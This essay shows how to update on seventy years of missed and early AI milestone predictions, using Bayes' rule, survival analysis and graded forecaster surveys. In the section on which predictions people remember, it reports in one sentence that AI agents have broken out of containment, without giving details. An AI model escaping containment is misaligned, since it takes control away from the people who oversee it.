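# How to update on a long record of missed AI milestone predictions

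## The question and the tools needed to answer it

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, the author of a leading Go program, guessed that machines might need ten more years to beat top players without a handicap. The program AlphaGo beat a professional about a year and a half later.

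People have been predicting dates for AI milestones for about seventy years. Many of the dates passed without the predicted capabilities, some of those capabilities then arrived suddenly, and in recent years forecasters have more often been too late than too early. The question is how far, and in which direction, this record should move anyone's estimate of when AI will change society as much as steam power and factories did.

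One common reaction is to discount current predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, had encountered the view that the field has a history of over-hype, so current projections are probably too optimistic as well. This makes some sense. If a builder has finished every house two years late, the next customer has reason to add two years to the quoted date, even without knowing why the houses run late.

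Other people point out that, in the same history, a computer did become chess champion. A milestone that misses its predicted date can still arrive, and it can arrive without warning. Demis Hassabis, who led the company that built AlphaGo, said in January 2016 that many researchers had expected to wait another five or ten years for a program that could beat a top human Go player, according to Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go* (2016). Predictions have continued to err on the late side since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* cites a September 2025 paper in which both AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) had underestimated progress on three standard AI tests.

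A person can hold both views at once, since one is about the people who predict dates and the other is about the machines. Neither view provides a number, and calculating one takes some definitions and a little probability.

### Milestones, arrival and slippage

A milestone is a stated capability whose arrival observers can date at least roughly, such as beating the reigning world chess champion in a match. "Real intelligence" is not a milestone, because people would disagree about when it arrived.

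Arrival is the first time a machine shows the capability, but its date can be ambiguous even in clear cases. By Google DeepMind's account, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, and then beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Using the second match instead of the first lengthens the interval after Coulom's guess from a year and a half to nearly two years. That difference hardly matters for Go, but the choice of date matters much more when years separate a technology's first demonstration from its ordinary use. Some forecasters ask about neither. For example, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build the system in less than a year if it chose to.

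Slippage occurs when a forecaster moves a predicted date later as time passes without the milestone arriving. Muehlhauser traced a clear case, that of the mathematician I. J. Good, through the original publications. In 1962 Good guessed that machines able to design their own successors would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had moved sixteen years later in the space of eight. A forecaster who predicted 1978 and made no later prediction would also have missed, but without slippage.

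### Transformative AI and its neighbours

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and gave a more detailed test. AI would pass if it did, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also pass if it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Surveillance systems or weapons could qualify if they directly drove a transition on that scale. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than "human-level AI", because a system might lack many human abilities and still transform the economy through a few fields of science.

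Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because it sounds so similar to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the sharper criticism that, even with Karnofsky's examples, it is far from obvious what would make a change "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution. For forecasting purposes, the criticism is fair. Historians dated the Industrial Revolution long afterwards and still argue over the dates, so transformative AI barely counts as a milestone.

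Forecasters mostly respond by predicting dates for more precisely defined milestones, though they choose different ones. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave separate dates for two milestones. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

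Forecasts for similar thresholds can differ by decades. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers reached a 50 percent chance in 2047. They asked others the same about every *occupation*, and the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect that the wording accounts for much of the gap. Answers also varied with the form of the question. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50 percent point for "every task" 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

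A 2026 forecasting panel shows the same danger when the thresholds themselves differ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed by 2028 at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster's date for AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2047, assuming it happens this century. Someone who labeled both answers "human-level AI" could report nineteen years of slippage when nobody had changed their mind. Forecasts belong in the same series only if they use the same threshold, and preferably the same wording.

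### Bayes' rule, survival and hazard

An invented forecast shows how the main tools work. Suppose a careful forecaster gives a milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving within twenty years (the *near* hypothesis) and, having no view about which year is likelier, puts 2.5 percent on each. The other 50 percent goes to the milestone arriving later or never (the *far* hypothesis). Ten years pass, and the milestone has not arrived.

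Bayes' rule gives the change in belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false: a horse at odds of 7 to 5 on winning has a 7 in 12 chance. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets it out, is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. If *near* is true, ten empty years had a probability of one half. If *far* is true, they were certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/2, the odds on *near* go from 1:1 to 1:2, and its probability falls from one half to one third.

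How far the odds fall depends on how likely *near* made arrival in the first ten years. If *near* had meant a 90 percent chance, the same decade without arrival would have had a probability of only 0.1, and the odds would have dropped to 1:10. So ten years without arrival are strong evidence against a confident short forecast but weak evidence against a vague one.

The survival function, written S(t), is the probability that the milestone has not arrived after t years. The name comes from medicine, where the event is usually a death or a relapse. In the example, S(0) is 1, S(10) is 0.75 and S(20) is 0.5.

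The hazard rate is the chance of arrival in the next short interval, given no arrival so far. For a single year, it is the forecast's probability for that year divided by the survival probability at the start of the year. In the first year of the example, this is 2.5 percent. After ten years without arrival it is 0.025/0.75, or 3.3 percent, and after fifteen it is 0.025/0.625, or 4 percent.

So the person now believes less in *near* than at the outset, but should still think arrival next year more likely than arrival in year one seemed at the start. The probability of *near* has fallen to one third, but if *near* is true, the milestone must come in one of the ten remaining years, rather than one of the original twenty. The probability of arrival next year is therefore a third of a tenth, or 3.3 percent. Someone who concludes from ten years without the milestone that arrival next year is even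 less likely has made a mistake, at least given these starting beliefs.

Other starting beliefs give other results. If everything in *far* was really "never", the hazard rate drops to zero in year twenty-one. If the chance is a known 5 percent every year, S(10) is 0.60 and S(20) is 0.36, and the chance for the coming year stays at 5 percent however long the wait has been. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, gives a medical example of each common shape: a constant hazard for healthy people, a rising one for leukaemia patients, a falling one for patients recovering from surgery, and one that rises and then falls for tuberculosis. It also notes that each function can be calculated from the other. In yearly steps, S is the product of (1 − hazard) over every year so far.

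Much of the argument over AI dates is about this shape, though rarely in those terms. People who treat seventy years of waiting as a bad sign are assuming that the hazard is low or falling, while those who point to the growth of money and computing power in the field are assuming that it is rising.

### "Not yet" is a censored observation

Most lists of AI predictions contain milestones that have not arrived. The true time to each one is unknown but longer than the time observed so far, so these milestones should not be left out or marked as failures. Doctors have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study closes. Clark and colleagues call such cases right-censored.

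Suppose that three of five invented milestones arrived, after 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other two are still open after 15 and 60 years. The median wait among the three that arrived is 20 years, which is too short because it excludes milestones for being slow or recent. Counting both open milestones as "never" overstates the wait, since the one open for 15 years has waited less time than two of the three that arrived.

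The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each case for as long as someone was watching it:

- At year 10 all five milestones are under observation and one arrives, so survival falls to 4/5.
- By year 20 the 15-year-old case has left the count. One of the remaining three arrives, and survival falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 0.53.
- At year 40 one of the last two arrives, and survival falls to 0.27.

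Survival first drops below one half at year 40, so the estimated median wait is 40 years, twice the figure from the arrivals alone. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the correction goes in the right direction.

The method requires that cases leave the count for reasons unrelated to their prospects. A milestone that is still open simply because it is only December 2026 meets this requirement. But a list of old AI predictions may well have lost some entries because people stopped mentioning milestones that looked hopeless, which would violate it.

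### The event and the forecaster

When a predicted date passes without the milestone, an observer can learn something about both the milestone and the person who named the date. The milestone's failure to arrive by then is the same evidence about the milestone whether or not anyone made a prediction. For example, Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and by the end of 1967 none was. An observer uses the fact that the milestone has not arrived to update on the survival function.

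How a missed prediction should change the weight we give a forecaster's next date depends on what the forecaster actually claimed. Someone who had given the chess milestone a 10 percent chance of being reached by 1967 would have ended the decade with a good reputation.

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) correctly predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, but its date was wrong by thirty years. In an email exchange a year after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon still called the set of four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. A person deciding how to treat a new date from the same source needs to know about the thirty-year error.

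### What the rules count

The rules for turning such a record into a forecast differ mainly in their inputs. Gott's rule, named after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, uses only an age, which for AGI could be the years since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. Laplace's rule of succession uses a number of failed trials, so the forecaster has to decide what counts as a trial. Davidson tried calendar years, growth in the total stock of researchers' work, and growth in the computing power used to develop AI. The last two account for effort as well as time. With his central settings, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted trials in calendar years and 15 percent when he counted them in computing power. Other forecasters start from measured progress. For example, the AI Futures Project has based its dates for an Automated Coder on the nonprofit evaluator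 METR's measurements of the length, in human working time, of the coding tasks AI systems can complete.

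## What the record of AI predictions contains

The best-known AI predictions come from a handful of researchers in the 1950s and 1960s, and most people know them as one-line quotations. Muehlhauser found many of the originals, and some are as bold as their reputation. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. He was 33 then, and died in 2016. In 1967 he said more definitely that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good's first guess, in 1959, was that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In the talk where he predicted a computer chess champion, Simon also predicted that within ten years computers would write music that critics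 would admire.

Other famous predictions look less bold in context. Writers often quote Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that involve dealing with rough, irregular surroundings, and in some kinds of problem solving and personal service. He may therefore have meant something well short of human-level AI.

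The boldest prediction may not be genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot built at Stanford, that quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later still called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes the robot as able to roam the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled thinking at the time that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could not find him using that range before 1981.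 Minsky's 1967 statement is much safer evidence of what he believed.

Many people doubted these predictions at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, Marvin Minsky offered to bet on what an existing IBM computer could do if someone programmed it properly. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

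The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, which Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. The first two groups' deadlines passed in 1992 and 2022, but the largest group has not yet been proved wrong. The median answer was in the middle bracket, probably towards its later end, so the typical respondent was also too early, though by much less than the famous forecasters. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

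After about 1973, the experts mostly stopped giving dates. In the collection he examined, Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Those years include the 1980s boom, when companies spent heavily on "expert systems", programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about commercial products. If so, the 1980s were not a second round of failed predictions of human-level AI, though people often describe them that way.

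### Where the collected predictions come from

By 2018 the research project AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Many statistical claims about such predictions rest on a much smaller collection, which contractors assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, analyzed 95 predictions and found that the most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this second finding was a mistake caused by how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

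AI Impacts later edited the collection, and Muehlhauser sorted its 65 predictions by who made them. Five came from AI scientists writing before 1971, 18 from a close circle of futurists who talked on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three groups make up about 70 percent of the total. MIRI had also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's co-founders was active on the mailing lists.

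Sixty-five predictions from people who read and argue with one another contain much less information than 65 independent ones. If the futurists were wrong, they probably made the same error, and counting it eighteen times makes it look better established than it is.

The collection supports the view that the earliest forecasters were hasty. The median prediction in the whole collection puts AI 30 years away, and all six predictions from before 1980 put it closer than that. AI Impacts (2015) calculated that this had a 1.6 percent probability of happening by chance, the same as six coin tosses all landing heads. The real probability is higher because the six forecasters came from one small field, so their predictions were not independent as coin tosses are. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows no similar shift later, as predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally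 far away.

### The same questions in 2016 and 2022

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the organizers decide whom to ask and record every answer before anyone knows the outcome. In 2016, Katja Grace asked leading AI researchers about 32 milestones, and 352 replied. Among other things, they estimated the year by which AI had a 50% chance of reaching each one. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the median answers in 2023.

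Alexander counted six milestones that arrived earlier than the median forecast and six that were late, including some that AI had still not reached. The dates in his table suggest eight were late, but three of those were late by a year or less. Two more arrived in the predicted year. Researchers had also given 90 percent confidence ranges, and only one of these failed, because AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

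In 2022 Grace asked a new, larger sample of researchers the same questions. This time Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived early and none that arrived late. Eight of the nine came so early that they fell outside the researchers' 90 percent ranges.

Some milestones had been met before the survey began. A program called Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, for example, but the 2022 panel expected this in 2027. Perhaps the panelists assumed that a question about a past event must mean something harder. ChatGPT provides a cleaner test, because it came out three months after the survey closed, and judges ruled that it met five milestones that no system had met before. The panel's median forecasts for those five were four, five, five, nine and ten years. The panel also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted order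 and the real one.

The finding that no milestones arrived late is less informative than it seems, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and nobody grading it in 2023 could have found a late one. The early arrivals are still informative.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
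| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By October 2026 |

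The last row is new since Alexander's grading. Both panels had put this milestone further away than any other. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarized a *Quanta* report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results on October 6, 2026, most of which its AI had produced from a single prompt. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses. Tim Santens wrote that one of the results was something he had considered "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the solutions to two unrelated problems used one of his favorite techniques, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

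This milestone arrived forty years before the 2016 panel's median forecast and eleven years before the 2022 panel's. A system that can do this should also match the top students in the Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest. The 2016 panel expected AI to do that in 2051 and the 2022 panel in 2027.

That makes eleven milestones in the 2022 survey that AI reached before their median predicted dates. Of the milestones not yet reached in 2023, only the video games Angry Birds and StarCraft had 2022 median dates that have since passed. Even if AI has reached neither, only two milestones are late, compared with eleven that were early.

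The 2016 survey is harder to bring up to date. Twelve of the milestones that were open in 2023 had median dates between 2023 and 2026, including translating as well as a fluent amateur, assembling any Lego set and writing a Top 40 song. Someone would have to judge whether AI has reached each one. It has probably reached several, but if it had reached none, most of the 2016 panel's dates would have been too early, despite the forty-year error in the other direction.

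### Mathematics from 2022 to 2026

Other forecasters made the same kind of error about mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

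Across this question and three about standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. All four questions depended on better language models, so these were not four independent failures. The participants were too optimistic about two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to be removing at least 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

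Forecasts about famous open problems were further off. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize.

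The following year, the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were more hopeful, with a median forecast of a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of these experts put the chance at 81 percent or above, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or below.

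In September 2026 AI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists it among several long-standing problems solved that year with substantial help from AI.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the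 proof.

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The forecast date was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz adds that many users do not keep their predictions current, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. A Claude model asked about a 40-day window put the chance at 0.05 percent.

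Alpöge guided the work for months, so a strict judge might credit the Riemann proof to a mathematician with an AI system. The 2054 forecast would still be wrong, given Navier–Stokes and the hundreds of results that needed only one prompt. The researchers had made that forecast less than two years before, and it was about 28 years too late.

### Scores for 2025 and 2026

Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026 he scored his own forecasts and those of several groups against what had happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

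In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He expected 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. He had given a 7 percent chance to AI solving a major open mathematics problem by December 2027. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within his stated ranges and two were much too slow.

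Todd thinks he made two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one because he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. During a period of steady progress, going from 2 to 4 percent can be as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a low score can turn into a high one quickly.

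People have also disagreed about how soon AI would match top human forecasters, and evidence on that question came quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver said it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own test by mid-2026.

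Some forecasts from this period were close to the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were also fairly close on two other tests, and their one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the forecast. However, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* records that respondents who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model had a much lower median forecast for FrontierMath, which o3 had already beaten by the end of 2024.

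People have underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would advance, but there is much less sign so far that they have underestimated its economic effects. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd and most of the forecasters he scored expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and they were right. This limits what predictions that put milestones too late can show about transformative AI, because its definition depends on its effects on society. Revenue is an exception to the economic pattern. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

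Company leaders erred in the other direction, but by Todd's reckoning they were only slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was too fast by a similar margin. It describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, but the best score on a test of fixing software bugs was 74.5 percent in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85. Most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions were on schedule.

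Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, and some grades depended on the baseline they chose. METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete had moved at 104 percent of the predicted pace when compared with a corrected curve, but at 66 percent when compared with the faulty curve they had originally published. By July 2026, newer data had raised the overall figure to about 75 percent. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that events were five months ahead of the scenario on one measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research.

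Some leaders' dates did pass unmet. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks several as missed:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The researcher Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 also failed. By September 2026, only one of the ledger's five settled predictions, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. But the site logs only what it calls the "loudest" predictions and had logged just eleven, so one in five is not the success rate of AI forecasts in general. The verdicts also depend on who is judging. Altman's prediction counts as a miss in the ledger, while Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own statement, that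 AI systems would function more like employees in 2025, to be fairly accurate.

### Which predictions people remember

Predictions of early dates are more likely to get into the record. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* attributes this to optimists being more likely to become experts and optimistic predictions being more likely to be published. The first effect could be large. In the MIRI collection, researchers working specifically on AGI expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did, according to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. They may have been right to expect it sooner, since they had studied the question more, and the data don't show whether the gap comes from expertise or enthusiasm.

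The second effect probably shaped the early record. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no view on how fast the field would move toward human-level AI, and that skeptics of rapid progress had less reason to write one down.

Skeptics' errors also disappear more easily, because "not for a very long time" sets no deadline. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and other computer scientists would say to wake them when AI agents broke out of containment or solved major mathematics problems, even the Millennium problems. Both have now happened. Aaronson complains that people respond by denying that they ever doubted it and naming some new feat that would change their minds. Todd reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics,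 and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Selection can also exaggerate the late errors. Researchers build benchmarks around tasks that machines look likely to learn soon, and news coverage follows the problems that AI solves rather than the ones it fails at. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky conceded that this objection applied to the earlier mathematical successes, since AI might have been solving famous problems that happened to suit it. He argued that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had for decades named it in advance as the result to watch for.

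Another reason AI predictions always seem too early is that nobody can turn out to have predicted human-level AI too late until it arrives. Every failed prediction of it so far must therefore be too early, and this would be true even if most forecasters were far too cautious. Errors in both directions can appear only for milestones that AI has reached. A computer became chess champion later than Simon predicted, and AI produced publishable theorems sooner than the 2016 panel predicted.

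## What a missed date tells us about the event and about the forecaster

A forecaster who has missed two dates deserves less trust, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much less. Suppose forecasters are either informative, meaning they can tell, imperfectly, whether a milestone is near, or uninformative, meaning they say it is near whatever the facts. A listener initially gives a new forecaster a 70 percent chance of being informative. Informative forecasters miss 30 percent of their deadlines, and uninformative ones miss 90 percent. These numbers are made up, but the method works with any others.

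A miss is three times as likely from an uninformative forecaster as from an informative one, so each miss divides the odds that the forecaster is informative by three. Those odds fall from 7:3 to 7:9 after one miss and to 7:27 after two. The listener's trust therefore falls from 70 percent to 44 percent, and then to about 21 percent.

### What the next warning is worth

The same forecaster now says for a third time that the milestone is coming soon. Suppose that informative forecasters say "soon" with probability 0.8 when the milestone really is near and 0.2 when it is not, while uninformative ones always say it. From a forecaster with no misses, the probability of hearing "soon" would have been

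- 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86 if the milestone is near, and
- 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44 if it is not.

For a forecaster with no misses, the likelihood ratio is 0.86/0.44, or about 1.95. After two misses, the probabilities are 0.959 and 0.835, and the ratio is only about 1.15. A listener who gave the milestone a 20 percent chance of being near would raise that to 33 percent after hearing the forecaster with no misses, but only to 22 percent after hearing the forecaster with two.

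The warning does not lower the listener's estimate below 20 percent in either case. As the misses accumulate, the likelihood ratio falls toward 1, where a warning carries no information, but it does not go below 1. False alarms weaken later warnings without making the event less likely. Only the years that pass without the event are evidence against an early arrival.

A warning could count against the event only if forecasters were more likely to say "soon" when the milestone was not near. If they said it with probability 0.3 when the milestone was near and 0.6 when it was not, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5, and hearing "soon" would be a reason to expect a longer wait. This might happen if people close to success kept quiet to protect a secret while people who were stuck made promises to keep their funding. The recent record of AI forecasts does not fit this pattern, since the people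 who expected fast progress have mostly been closer to the results.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The 30 percent miss rate assumed for an informative forecaster is probably too low. If someone who always says "soon" is wrong 90 percent of the time, the milestone must be near in only one case out of ten. In 100 such cases, an informative forecaster would say "soon" correctly 8 times and wrongly 18 times, a miss rate of 69 percent. Two misses would then lower the listener's trust in the forecaster only from 70 to 58 percent, and the next warning would still have a likelihood ratio of 1.65. When an event is rare, even good forecasters' warnings are mostly false alarms. A 30 percent miss rate would fit a forecaster who chose milestones that were easier to predict.

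How much trust to withdraw also depends on how confident the forecaster was. Alexander gives two examples in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. In the first, some people think each new weapon that the United States gives Ukraine carries a 2 percent chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike, and others think the chance is zero. An observer who starts with even odds between the two views should still give the worried side a 48.5 percent chance of being right after three deliveries without a strike. In the second, a pundit puts a 90 percent chance on every Republican election victory leading to dictatorship. An observer who starts with even odds that the pundit is right should have almost no trust left after three victories without a dictatorship. Most of the famous early AI predictions came without probabilities, so it is hard to say which example they resemble.

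The example also treats each miss as independent evidence. If two forecasters relied on the same mistaken idea, the second miss adds little, and trust in them should stay closer to 44 percent than to 21. Something like this happened in early AI. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck, who report that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed great chess playing contained the core of human intellect. Anyone who believed that and saw chess programs improving would expect general intelligence fairly soon.

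Simon's misses also don't automatically count against other forecasters. They matter for a forecaster in 2026 only to the extent that the two reason alike, and the field has learned something since Simon's predictions. According to Muehlhauser, most AI researchers had realized by the mid-1970s how hard human-level AI would be, and during the 1980s boom some of the older ones warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. The same person can also forecast better when the evidence improves. Weather forecasters improved when they got satellites, so we don't judge today's forecasts by those of 1950. Simon had a handful of programs to go on, while forecasters now have years of measurements of what AI systems can do.

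A forecaster's record can also raise our trust in them. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews reconsiders the people who warned early about transformative AI. As a journalist in 2015, he wrote that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. He now says he was wrong and trusts that community "much, much more". One reason is that two of its members, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, although they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Another is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection that AI infrastructure investment would reach $520 billion in 2026, when it was actually on track to reach $650–700 billion.

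This update is reasonable, but it is easy to take too far. Matthews picked these forecasters after he knew who had done well, and he works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which belongs to the same circle. Being right about next year's benchmarks also doesn't show that someone can predict when an industrial revolution will happen. Matthews admits that trusting a whole community is a crude rule. He is still extremely skeptical of predictions that the economy will grow 30 percent a year, though in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright.

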